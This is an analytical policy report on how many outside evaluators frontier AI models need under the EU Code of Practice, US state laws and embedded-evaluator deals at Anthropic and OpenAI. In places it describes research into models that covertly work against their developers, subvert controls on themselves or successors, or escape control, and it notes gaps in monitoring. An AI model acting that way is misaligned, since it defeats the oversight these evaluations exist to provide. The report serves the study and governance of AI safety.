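- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do.

The company must add any other systemic risks it identifies to its list. Unless an exemption applies, it needs an outside evaluation of every risk on the list, in addition to its own evaluation.

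One organisation could do all four, but most testers specialise. Manipulation may be the hardest area to find testers for. None of the named outside tests of the ten OpenAI and Anthropic releases from 2026 focused specifically on it.

An outside evaluator needs expertise in the risk, experience of evaluating models and good information security, and must agree to protect any commercial secrets it sees. Signs of expertise are a doctorate, three years' work in a relevant field, or having designed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used. The experience requirement could hold back new organisations, which may need a contract to gain the experience that would qualify them for one. Hiring staff from an existing tester would get round this, but it wouldn't add to the total number of testers.

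The evaluator must also be independent, which Samwald and colleagues define as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. They do not specify how much a developer can pay an evaluator before the evaluator becomes financially dependent on it.

Evaluators must get enough time to design or adapt a test, fix its bugs, run it and analyse the results. For most risks and methods, the Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period. This is guidance rather than a fixed minimum, and it covers all of the work, including days without access to the model. A company could argue that two weeks of access is enough for a tester that prepares beforehand, as UK AISI has done. The four days that SecureBio got with GPT-6 Astra would be harder to defend.

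Besides time, the company must give an evaluator adequate computing and engineering support and, where appropriate, access to the model's reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards.

### A flagship, an update and an unanswered call

Suppose a company plans to release a flagship model that beats its predecessor on every relevant benchmark. It can't claim the first exemption, so it needs outside evaluators for all four risks. Advertising for 20 business days and then giving the testers 20 business days would take eight weeks, plus time to negotiate contracts, so the company would have to start looking well before the model was finished. It could save time by going straight to testers it already knows, because it has to show a proper search only if it ends up without an evaluator.

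By the release date, the company must normally send a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It must include any available reports from the outside evaluators and explain why the company chose those evaluators.

Three months later, the company releases an update that is cheaper to run. It matches the flagship on biology, manipulation and loss of control, but its score on a hacking benchmark rises from 40% to 55%. The first exemption applies to one risk at a time, so the update needs an outside hacking evaluation but may be exempt from the other three. To claim the exemption for a risk, the company must meet three conditions:

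- It foresees no materially different way for the model to cause that kind of harm.
- The update scores no higher than the older model on quick, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- It knows of no change in design, behaviour or safeguards, and no other reason, that would suggest a material increase in risk.

The company makes this comparison itself and justifies it in its report. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes the exempt model as "already proven comparably safe", which makes the exemption sound stricter than it is. Quick benchmarks can miss a large improvement. If the flagship already scored 98%, a far more capable update could gain at most two percentage points. Companies must allow a safety margin for measurement errors, but a margin is hard to choose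 when the test can no longer distinguish the two models.

The older model can also be one that no outsider has tested. It qualifies as a reference if it was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, the company knows enough about it, and the company has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The third case is a small company with a new model and no contacts among testers. It keeps a public call for evaluators open for 20 business days and contacts those it has identified, but nobody accepts. The Code gives a public call of this length as an example of a sufficient search, though the search must also begin early. The company may then release the model without an outside evaluation, but it must still do its own tests to the full standard and explain the failed search to the AI Office. Small companies may also ask the AI Office for help.

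The company must also account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Suppose its limit for hacking is a score of 40%, its model scores 30%, and it normally adds five points for error. Without outside testers it might add 12 points, which would put the model over the limit. It would then have to strengthen the safeguards and assess the model again. But Samwald and colleagues do not set the size of the addition, so a less careful company could add six points and go ahead.

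After release, the company must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. This duty applies even if testers are scarce, but a model that qualifies as similarly safe is exempt. Evaluators can publish their findings, and the company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. Outsiders therefore get a second chance to test the model, but those who were too busy before release may still be too busy afterwards.

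The untested model may also serve as the reference for later ones. A reference model from after July 2025 must have completed the company's full risk assessment, but this can include a valid exemption from outside evaluation. One unanswered call could therefore let the company skip outside tests of several later updates, as long as none of them is materially more dangerous.

### How a shortage reduces the duty

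Suppose companies would need *D* outside evaluations in a year if every search succeeded, and qualified testers can complete *K*. The number of evaluations the Code effectively requires is then

*R* = min(*D*, *K*)

If *D* is 60 and *K* is 40, then 20 searches fail and 40 evaluations take place. If some testers then leave for jobs at AI companies and *K* falls to 25, the Code requires only 25 evaluations. Every company can still comply, because the exemption doesn't require companies to delay a release until a tester is free.

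If a new tester answers a call, the company can no longer claim that it found nobody, so *R* also rises with *K* until it reaches *D*. This is an advantage over a purely voluntary system, in which a developer can ignore a qualified tester. Public calls would also show new organisations where there is work.

Because testers specialise, the calculation has to be done separately for each risk. The formula also treats *K* as fixed, although companies can affect it through the pay, time and access they offer.

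The AI Office should be able to measure the shortage, since companies must report every failed search for outside testers to it. The public may not be able to, because companies have to publish only summaries of their reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. A yearly count of failed searches for each risk, published by the AI Office, would be better evidence of a shortage than job adverts or testers' complaints.

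### The argument over compulsory testing

Compulsory outside assessment was perhaps the most disputed part of the Code while experts were drafting it. In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments specifically for models with systemic risk. The final version has ten, a change the law firm Freshfields describes as significant streamlining. Outside evaluation remains in the final version, in an appendix on model evaluation.

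In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, a position statement from the think tank interface, Soder and Oueslati (2025) report that industry representatives increasingly opposed making outside assessment compulsory before release. Soder and Oueslati wanted it required by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. They also wanted the AI Office to accredit assessors, and the EU and its member states to help fund them.

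Soder and Oueslati accepted that the market for assessors was young, but argued that a firm duty would give new organisations enough certainty to enter it. They pointed out that the EU already requires yearly outside scrutiny of the largest online platforms, where assessors were also new to the work. They also thought the cost would be minimal for companies that spend millions or billions on training. The cost argument is sound, but a low cost doesn't help a company that can't find anyone to hire.

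The final rule is close to their proposal, since 20 business days is four working weeks, but it is looser in three ways. It adds the exemption for similar models. It gives the 20-day call as an example of a proper search instead of a minimum. It also exempts a company that fails to appoint a qualified assessor, whereas their proposal would do so only if none could be found. If a qualified tester turned down a contract because it offered four days of access, the company could therefore claim the Code's exemption but not the proposed one. The AI Office could reasonably refuse to accept such a search, because signatories agree to interpret the Code in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

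The best reason for the second exemption is that a company shouldn't have to hold back a model because of a shortage it didn't cause. Without the exemption, a small developer might be unable to release a fairly safe model because larger competitors had booked every qualified tester months ahead. In August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that few outside organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Its members are developers with an interest in this argument, but the small number of named testers in each risk area supports the Forum's claim. An absolute rule could also encourage companies to hire anyone who looked qualified on paper.

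This defence is convincing for a small company releasing its first model, but weaker for the largest developers. None of them caused the shortage alone, but together they add to it by hiring specialists and giving testers very little time. The exemption treats both kinds of company alike. The drafters could have required more from a company that claims it repeatedly, such as helping to pay for training new testers.

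### A low and a high estimate of yearly demand

Most of the signatories probably don't make models with systemic risk. Of the roughly 21 flagship models released in 2025, about 17 came from companies that signed the safety chapter. The low case below uses these 17 and assumes that eight are similar enough to earlier models to be exempt for every risk.

The high case uses the faster pace of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had released at least 11 flagships by 17 November, a rate of about 13 a year. The high case adds seven from xAI, Google and Mistral, the same number as in 2025, and assumes two each from Amazon and Microsoft, for a total of 24. It also assumes that none is exempt.

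The high case also includes some repeat assessments. A company must update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one is less than a month away, or the model counts as similarly safe. The estimate includes four such updates, one each from Google, Mistral, Amazon and Microsoft, and assumes they all need new outside tests.

| | Low case | High case |
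|---|---|---|
| Flagship releases | 17 | 24 |
| Exempt as similarly safe | 8 | 0 |
| Six-month updates that need new tests | 0 | 4 |
| Models to evaluate | 9 | 28 |
| Compulsory risks per model | 4 | 4 |
| Outside evaluations per year | 36 | 112 |

At 20 business days each, that would take one testing team, whatever its size, between 144 and 448 weeks. The range is wide mainly because nobody outside the companies and the AI Office knows how often companies claim the first exemption. The true figure is probably nearer the low end, since many flagship models are modest updates and companies don't have to repeat earlier assessments that are still valid. But it could be higher if companies identify more than four risks.

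The estimate leaves out Meta and DeepSeek. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that publishing a model under an open licence doesn't exempt it from the Act's rules on systemic risk. These companies may therefore need outside testers too.

The ten OpenAI and Anthropic releases from 2026 give a rough idea of how far current testing falls short. With no exemptions, they would have needed 40 evaluations. Named outsiders did 16 of these, testing four releases for biological dangers, five for hacking and, on a generous reading, seven for something related to loss of control. The other 24 are not necessarily breaches, because some releases were probably exempt for some risks and companies don't name every tester.

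### What the Commission can check and test itself

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of requests asked about safety, security, monitoring and independent outside evaluations.

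The Commission hasn't named the companies that received these requests. Arab 48 reports that more than 30 companies replied about safety and security, but Mondaq links that number to separate requests about copyright and training data. Mondaq's account is more plausible, because far fewer than 30 companies make models with systemic risk.

If a company's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 of the Act, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to help. The resulting evidence wouldn't depend on the company's choice of tester, but the evaluations would add to the demand for testers. The Commission's experts would probably come from the same small group that companies use, and anyone who had tested a model for its developer would be a poor choice to check it for the regulator. In biology, where SecureBio is often the only named tester,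 the Commission might struggle to find a second team.

The Commission has also considered more binding rules on method. *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that in May 2025 the Commission told EU lawmakers that evaluators' reviews of one another's work would inform secondary legislation on how to conduct model evaluations. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has since mentioned guidance for companies on how to evaluate their models and how long this takes. Firm guidance on time could matter a lot, because the 20-day figure is only an example.

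The AI Office is also working out who counts as a qualified evaluator. At a workshop on 15 July 2026, it proposed a system for scoring evaluators on qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Participants broadly welcomed the idea but asked for clearer criteria, including on financial independence. The system is for evaluators that companies hire. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the workshop excluded the experts whom the Commission may appoint.

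Experts from 19 organisations attended the workshop. That number is a poor estimate of how many testers are available, because the AI Office also considered applicants' work on AI governance and gave them only nine days to apply. The European Commission says more than 70 organisations attended an earlier workshop, in December 2024, but attendance doesn't show that an organisation can test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.

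The pass mark will affect both how much testing the Code requires and how good that testing is. If 12 organisations can test for hacking and a strict standard excludes six of them, more companies will fail to find a qualified evaluator and be able to claim the second exemption. A lax standard would produce more evaluations but less reliable ones. The AI Office could reduce this problem by using grades instead of a single pass mark. A company that couldn't get a top-rated evaluator would then have to accept a lower-rated one, if any was available, instead of claiming the exemption. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluators raises the idea of public qualification tiers and asks whether a regulator such as the AI Office should do the grading.

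## How much testing do US state and federal rules require?

As of November 2026, no US law requires an outsider to test each frontier model. Illinois comes closest, requiring a yearly audit of every large developer from 2028. California and New York require developers to disclose how they handle the most serious risks. Two newer California laws set rules for AI auditors but don't require anyone to hire one.

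| Law | Applies to | Main requirement | Duties begin | Outside engagements required per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of very large models | Disclosure | 1 January 2026 | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of very large models | Disclosure | 1 January 2027 | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of very large models | Disclosure and a yearly audit | 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 | One audit per large developer, perhaps 5 to 10 in total |
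| California SB 813 | Auditors that want state recognition | Meeting the state's criteria | Criteria due by 1 May 2027 | None |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who audits compliance with state AI law | Registration | 1 January 2029 | None |

The EU's Code of Practice, by comparison, might require between 36 and 112 outside evaluations a year.

### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. According to the California Governor's office (2025), the law also protects whistleblowers, lets companies and the public report serious incidents to the state, and introduces fines. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach.

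According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), neither law requires an audit. Both generally require developers to assess AI risks and disclose how they manage them, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). A company could probably do both without hiring an outside tester.

A July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required yearly third-party audits (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), but the final law does not require them.

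### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois became the first state to require such audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Both parties supported the bill. The Illinois House passed it 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later training counts towards the total, so an updated version of a very large model is also a frontier model. The audit requirement applies to developers of these models that, together with affiliated companies, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes these definitions and thresholds as close to those in California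 and New York.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI almost certainly qualify. A few others, such as Amazon and Microsoft, may qualify if their models are large enough. Five to ten audits a year is therefore a reasonable guess.

Suppose one of these companies releases five models in 2028. For each release, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also hire an auditor once that year and send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. The company could do all this without letting an outsider test a model, because it could state in each transparency report that no outside evaluator took part.

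The auditor assesses the company's internal controls and decides whether the company has substantially complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and reporting. The company must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, but it can make the auditor read them on its premises and restrict note-taking. The Act doesn't mention access to the models, so an auditor who wanted to run tests would have to argue that the audit couldn't be done properly without testing.

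The audit could still lead to more testing, because a company's framework must explain how it uses third parties to assess risks, and the state can fine a company for breaking its own framework. If a company promised an outside biology test before every release, the auditor would check that those tests took place. But this gives companies a reason to promise little, since a promise of outside tests "where appropriate" would be much easier to keep.

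The fines are small for companies of this size. A first violation, such as failing to have an audit, costs at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company the audit rule covers. Later violations cost up to $3 million each. Publicity may be a stronger incentive, because a company must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

### Why audits need partly different people

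An auditor in Illinois mostly has to compare what a company did with what it promised. The Act requires the auditor to follow generally accepted auditing standards and to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety. An accounting or consulting firm could probably meet this requirement by bringing in a few specialists. It would not need a virologist to judge a model's laboratory advice or an engineer to build a test network for the model to attack.

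Suppose an audit needs five ordinary auditors and one specialist in frontier-model safety for eight weeks (these numbers are invented). Ten audits would then take 400 weeks of work from ordinary auditors but only 80 from specialists. At 48 working weeks a year, the specialists' share is less than a year's work for two people.

The audits would still take some people away from model testing. A senior person has to judge whether a company's risk assessment is technically sound, as METR did with part of Anthropic's February risk report, and testing organisations also want such people. But audits are easier to schedule, because the company and the auditor can agree on dates months ahead, while a tester has to be free when the model is ready.

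### California's rules for auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state recognise private bodies, called independent verification organisations, as able to assess the risks of AI systems. Companies, nonprofits and universities can apply. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must set out the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and the state must consider their technical staff and independence. The organisations can charge the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result.

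The law expressly does not require developers to use these organisations. If someone sues a developer over harm caused by its AI, having had an audit is relevant to the case, though not conclusive. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. But an audit that found problems the developer never fixed could help the plaintiff, so a developer that knows of problems it doesn't want revealed might prefer not to have one.

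AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody can offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The law's definition, given in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), covers checks of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can help make a pathogen probably falls outside that definition, so SecureBio might not need to register for its usual work.

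Several of the independence rules affect who is available:

- An auditor can't assign someone who, in the past 12 months, worked at the company on the matters under audit.
- An auditor can't evaluate its own work. If SecureBio had designed part of a developer's biology assessment, it could not then audit that part.
- Individuals can't seek or negotiate a job with the company while they are auditing it.

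An earlier draft of AB 1405 would also have barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which governs audits of US public companies, requires a wait in some such cases. Under the final version of AB 1405, auditors can join the company as soon as the audit ends. This may make auditing more attractive to young specialists, but it also makes them easier for developers to hire away.

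AB 1405 gives licensed accountants an easier route. If they follow their own profession's standards, they are treated as meeting the bill's rules on independence and audit reports. The same applies to the rule that an audit team must have the specialised knowledge it needs, although the accountants' standards also require competence. Large accounting firms could therefore enter the market quickly, but they would add a lot of capacity for audits and very little for testing models.

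To avoid duplicate work, California's SB 813 requires the state to accept, where practicable, reports that auditors prepared for substantially similar rules. An audit for Illinois might therefore count in California too, which would save auditors' time but leave new firms with fewer contracts to compete for.

### What the California expert group recommended

On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to put both laws into effect sooner and asked a group of experts to recommend further changes. According to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*, the proposals being considered included placing a verification organisation inside each frontier company and having such organisations set the standard for verifying companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments.

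Newsom published the group's report on 18 November. The group's members were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the academics Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Hadfield had already proposed a similar system of licensed private regulators in 2023 with Jack Clark of Anthropic.

Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the group wants compulsory independent testing at all stages of training, development and deployment. The group also wants the state, rather than the companies, to set baseline safety and security rules for audits, drawing on national and international standards. The state would license auditors and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

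It is less clear what the group concluded about placing auditors inside companies. Neither Random Lengths News nor CalMatters lists this among the recommendations.

Compulsory testing at every stage would take far more people than the Illinois audits. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were together releasing about 13 flagship models a year. The Illinois law's definition of catastrophic risk includes three dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks by a model without human oversight, and a model escaping control. If California required one outside test per model for each danger, the two companies would need 39 tests a year. Testing at three stages would raise that to 117. The state could require fewer tests by letting testers reuse earlier results, but a model may change a great deal between early training and release.

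The group also suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, had told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. State assignment would reduce that pressure, but it would help less in areas such as autonomy, where there may be only one experienced tester to assign.

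Another proposal, a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors, could make testing more expensive. The group wants the money to go to CalCompute, a public computing project. If testing were compulsory, companies couldn't avoid the surcharge by skipping tests, but they would have another reason to choose a cheap auditor.

None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to sign them. In his statement on the report, Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and powers to shut down models. The part of the statement that CalMatters quotes does not mention compulsory testing.

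### Congress and the future of the state laws

The FRONTIER Act would write testing requirements into federal law, but Congress had not passed it. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reported in October that Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, supported the bill. Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, had called for a committee vote in September. The White House Accord, which six companies signed that month, provides for outside auditors but is voluntary.

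Congress could also override the state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In November 2026, when CalMatters reported on the California group, there were still no federal AI rules to replace the state ones.

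A federal testing law would not necessarily end the audits in Illinois. The Illinois Act lets a company comply by following federal rules instead, but only if those rules require independent audits at least as strict as the Act's. If the FRONTIER Act required tests of models but not audits of companies, developers would need both the federal tests and the Illinois audits, unless Congress expressly overrode the state law.

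### When the duties begin

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53's disclosure duties begin |
| July 2026 | Pritzker signs SB 315 |
| 9 September 2026 | Newsom signs SB 813 and AB 1405 |
| 18 November 2026 | Newsom publishes the expert group's recommendations |
| **1 January 2027** | **The RAISE Act takes effect; Illinois begins requiring transparency reports and company filings** |
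| 1 May 2027 | California's criteria for verification organisations are due |
| 1 May or 1 December 2027 | California's registry of auditors is due (Mondaq gives both dates) |
| **1 January 2028** | **Illinois begins requiring safety frameworks and yearly audits** |

The duties are concentrated on the two dates in bold. The first date will mostly create work for developers' own compliance staff. The second could cause a shortage of auditors, because every developer that already qualifies becomes subject to the audit rule on the same day.

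The Illinois Act doesn't specify when in the year an audit must take place. Developers may prefer to wait, since an auditor who starts in January 2028 would have almost no record of compliance to check. If ten developers spread their eight-week audits evenly over the year, two teams could do them all. If all ten waited for the last 12 weeks, they would need ten teams, because no team would have time for a second audit. Illinois could prevent this by giving developers different deadlines.

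### Minimal compliance and guaranteed demand

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, worries that legal mandates produce poor assessments. He told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess something only to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes.

Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, expects competition between auditors to make this worse, because developers would choose whoever met the minimum rules fastest and most cheaply. He compares this with credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank could go to another agency if the first wouldn't give its package of loans the top rating. Scholl was criticising a proposal under which developers would opt in to checks in return for some protection from lawsuits,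 but developers in Illinois will also choose and pay their own auditors.

A shortage of auditors may at first limit the risk of lenient audits. When the law requires an audit and only two or three firms can do one, a developer can't easily dismiss a strict auditor. Replacing an auditor gets easier as more firms enter the market, so the risk may grow as the shortage ends.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator who wrote AB 1405, accepts that companies may test models for show but thinks strong legal requirements can prevent it. Supporters can also argue that mandates give new testing organisations reliable demand, as Soder and Oueslati did in the EU. SB 813 is designed to support an ecosystem of independent evaluators, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*.

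This is a good argument for a law that requires testing, but a weak one for the laws the states have passed. SB 813 offers evaluators a credential without guaranteeing them customers. The Illinois law does guarantee customers, but if each audit took 48 staff-weeks, as in the example above, ten audits a year would employ only about ten people. Most would be ordinary auditors, so a biologist deciding whether to start a testing organisation would have little reason to count on this work.

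The California group's proposals would create much more demand for model testers, and having the state assign them would stop developers from choosing lenient ones. Scholl objects that random assignment would also remove the competition that is supposed to make auditors improve. But by his own account, that competition mainly rewards speed and low cost. Instead of assigning auditors at random, the state could give more work to the best ones, if it can identify them. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists suggests that evaluators share their results so that others can judge their quality, which would give the state some evidence for those decisions.

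## How many people does it take to place outside evaluators inside AI companies?

The two teams of embedded evaluators whose size is public, METR's at Anthropic and Apollo Research's at OpenAI, have six people each. Placing one permanent team of that size at each of six developers would take 36 people, more than METR's whole technical staff.

Someone who tests each release usually gets a nearly finished model for days or weeks before moving on to another company's model, while an embedded team stays with one company for months. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow how the company decides to build and deploy them, and speak directly to employees. They can also check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, which nobody can learn by questioning a model.

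Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model could not have caught the behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do embedded evaluations, but a test just before release can't show how a company responded to warnings six months earlier.

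### Three promises in September

The idea became a public commitment in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He first proposed that every frontier company give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The team would verify safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models.

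Amodei wanted these evaluators to be permanent, because companies would find it easier to agree on common standards if outsiders could verify that everyone was following them. His proposal would require many people, since a team stationed permanently at one company couldn't also test another's models.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September that his company would do the same. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he called evaluators with employee-like access a good idea.

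Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A company could probably keep that pledge by hiring an auditor who never works in its offices, so Amodei and Altman had promised more than the Accord requires.

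### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR's six people this access. They have company hardware, office space and internal tools roughly similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models, according to Reuters. Otherwise, Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports, employees can share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

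Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators:

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Information for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Needs no approval, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third | Roughly what an employee sees | Similar to the second tier |

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. SecureBio is in the first, where it published a pilot review of an earlier risk report and is now reviewing part of the August report. After that review, Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access. For now, the first tier probably occupies fewer people, because SecureBio can finish a review and return to testing other companies' models.

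Anthropic compares the third tier to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts that six people with an employee's access will spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents an employee gets, and that some things will go unreviewed.

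Krell offers no figures, but METR's study of AI acceleration at Anthropic, which might have taken 22 to 55 staff-weeks, gives a rough way to check his claim. A team of six working 48 weeks a year has 288 staff-weeks, enough for five to 13 such studies if it did nothing else. The team could investigate several important questions in depth, but could not follow everything a company of Anthropic's size does.

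### Four organisations at OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. It assigned each a particular subject, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Organisation | Team | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | 6 people for 4 months | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
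| METR | No public figure | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and probably another test of its monitoring |
| Goodfire | No public figure | What happens inside models during training |
| Transluce | No public figure | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from scores. METR's part is less settled than Apollo's, because OpenAI describes METR's two assessments as intended and the agreement on the second is preliminary.

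Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its team will look for attempts by models to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will study whether training rewards such attempts, whether tests can provoke them, whether they happen when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind them. OpenAI will supply code, training data, records of training runs and intermediate versions of models.

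This access is limited to agreed questions, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though it has agreed not to hide data just because it looks bad. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, but Apollo can suggest names.

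Many safety researchers think this falls far short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). None can read OpenAI staff's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the employees OpenAI fired in October, called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wants to abandon quietly.

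OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Its evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and there is a process for getting formal statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Ahmad may be right about that, but the critics are right about the pledge. An employee doesn't usually need approval for each new colleague she talks to, or leave after four months. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of partners, but he also says they don't meet Altman's commitment.

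Narrow access helps capacity by letting Apollo's six people return to other work sooner, but it can also waste their time. If an engineer outside the approved group offers Apollo useful information, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, and a delay of a few days matters in a four-month project.

Goodfire's team may add little outside capacity. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its main audience will be OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but it will serve the public as an independent evaluator only to the extent that it reports its own conclusions about OpenAI's safety.

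### Which testers will accept the terms

Rules on publication affect who is willing to do this work. A nonprofit whose donors fund it to inform the public has little reason to put six people on a project it can't describe. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

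Anthropic's terms give METR much of what it asked for. The company can't block METR's findings, and METR can publicly criticise redactions. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from that study, far more than the categories it announced in October would allow. The study began in August, so it may have been under older terms. If redactions remove as much evidence from later reports, nonprofits may find the work less attractive.

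At OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can make the refusal public. A consulting firm that the developer pays may accept tighter restrictions, so strict terms would leave more of the work to the evaluators with the strongest financial ties to the companies.

### How much of each tester's staff the teams take

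METR's six-person team at Anthropic makes up more than 12% of the organisation, which has fewer than 50 people. If all six are technical staff, they are 24% of METR's 25 technical staff. A second team of six technical staff at OpenAI would raise that share to 48% and leave 13 technical staff for all other work.

Money is a much smaller constraint. METR planned to use its own funds, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Even at METR's top advertised salary, the six would cost about $3 million a year, or 4% of the $71 million that donors had recently committed.

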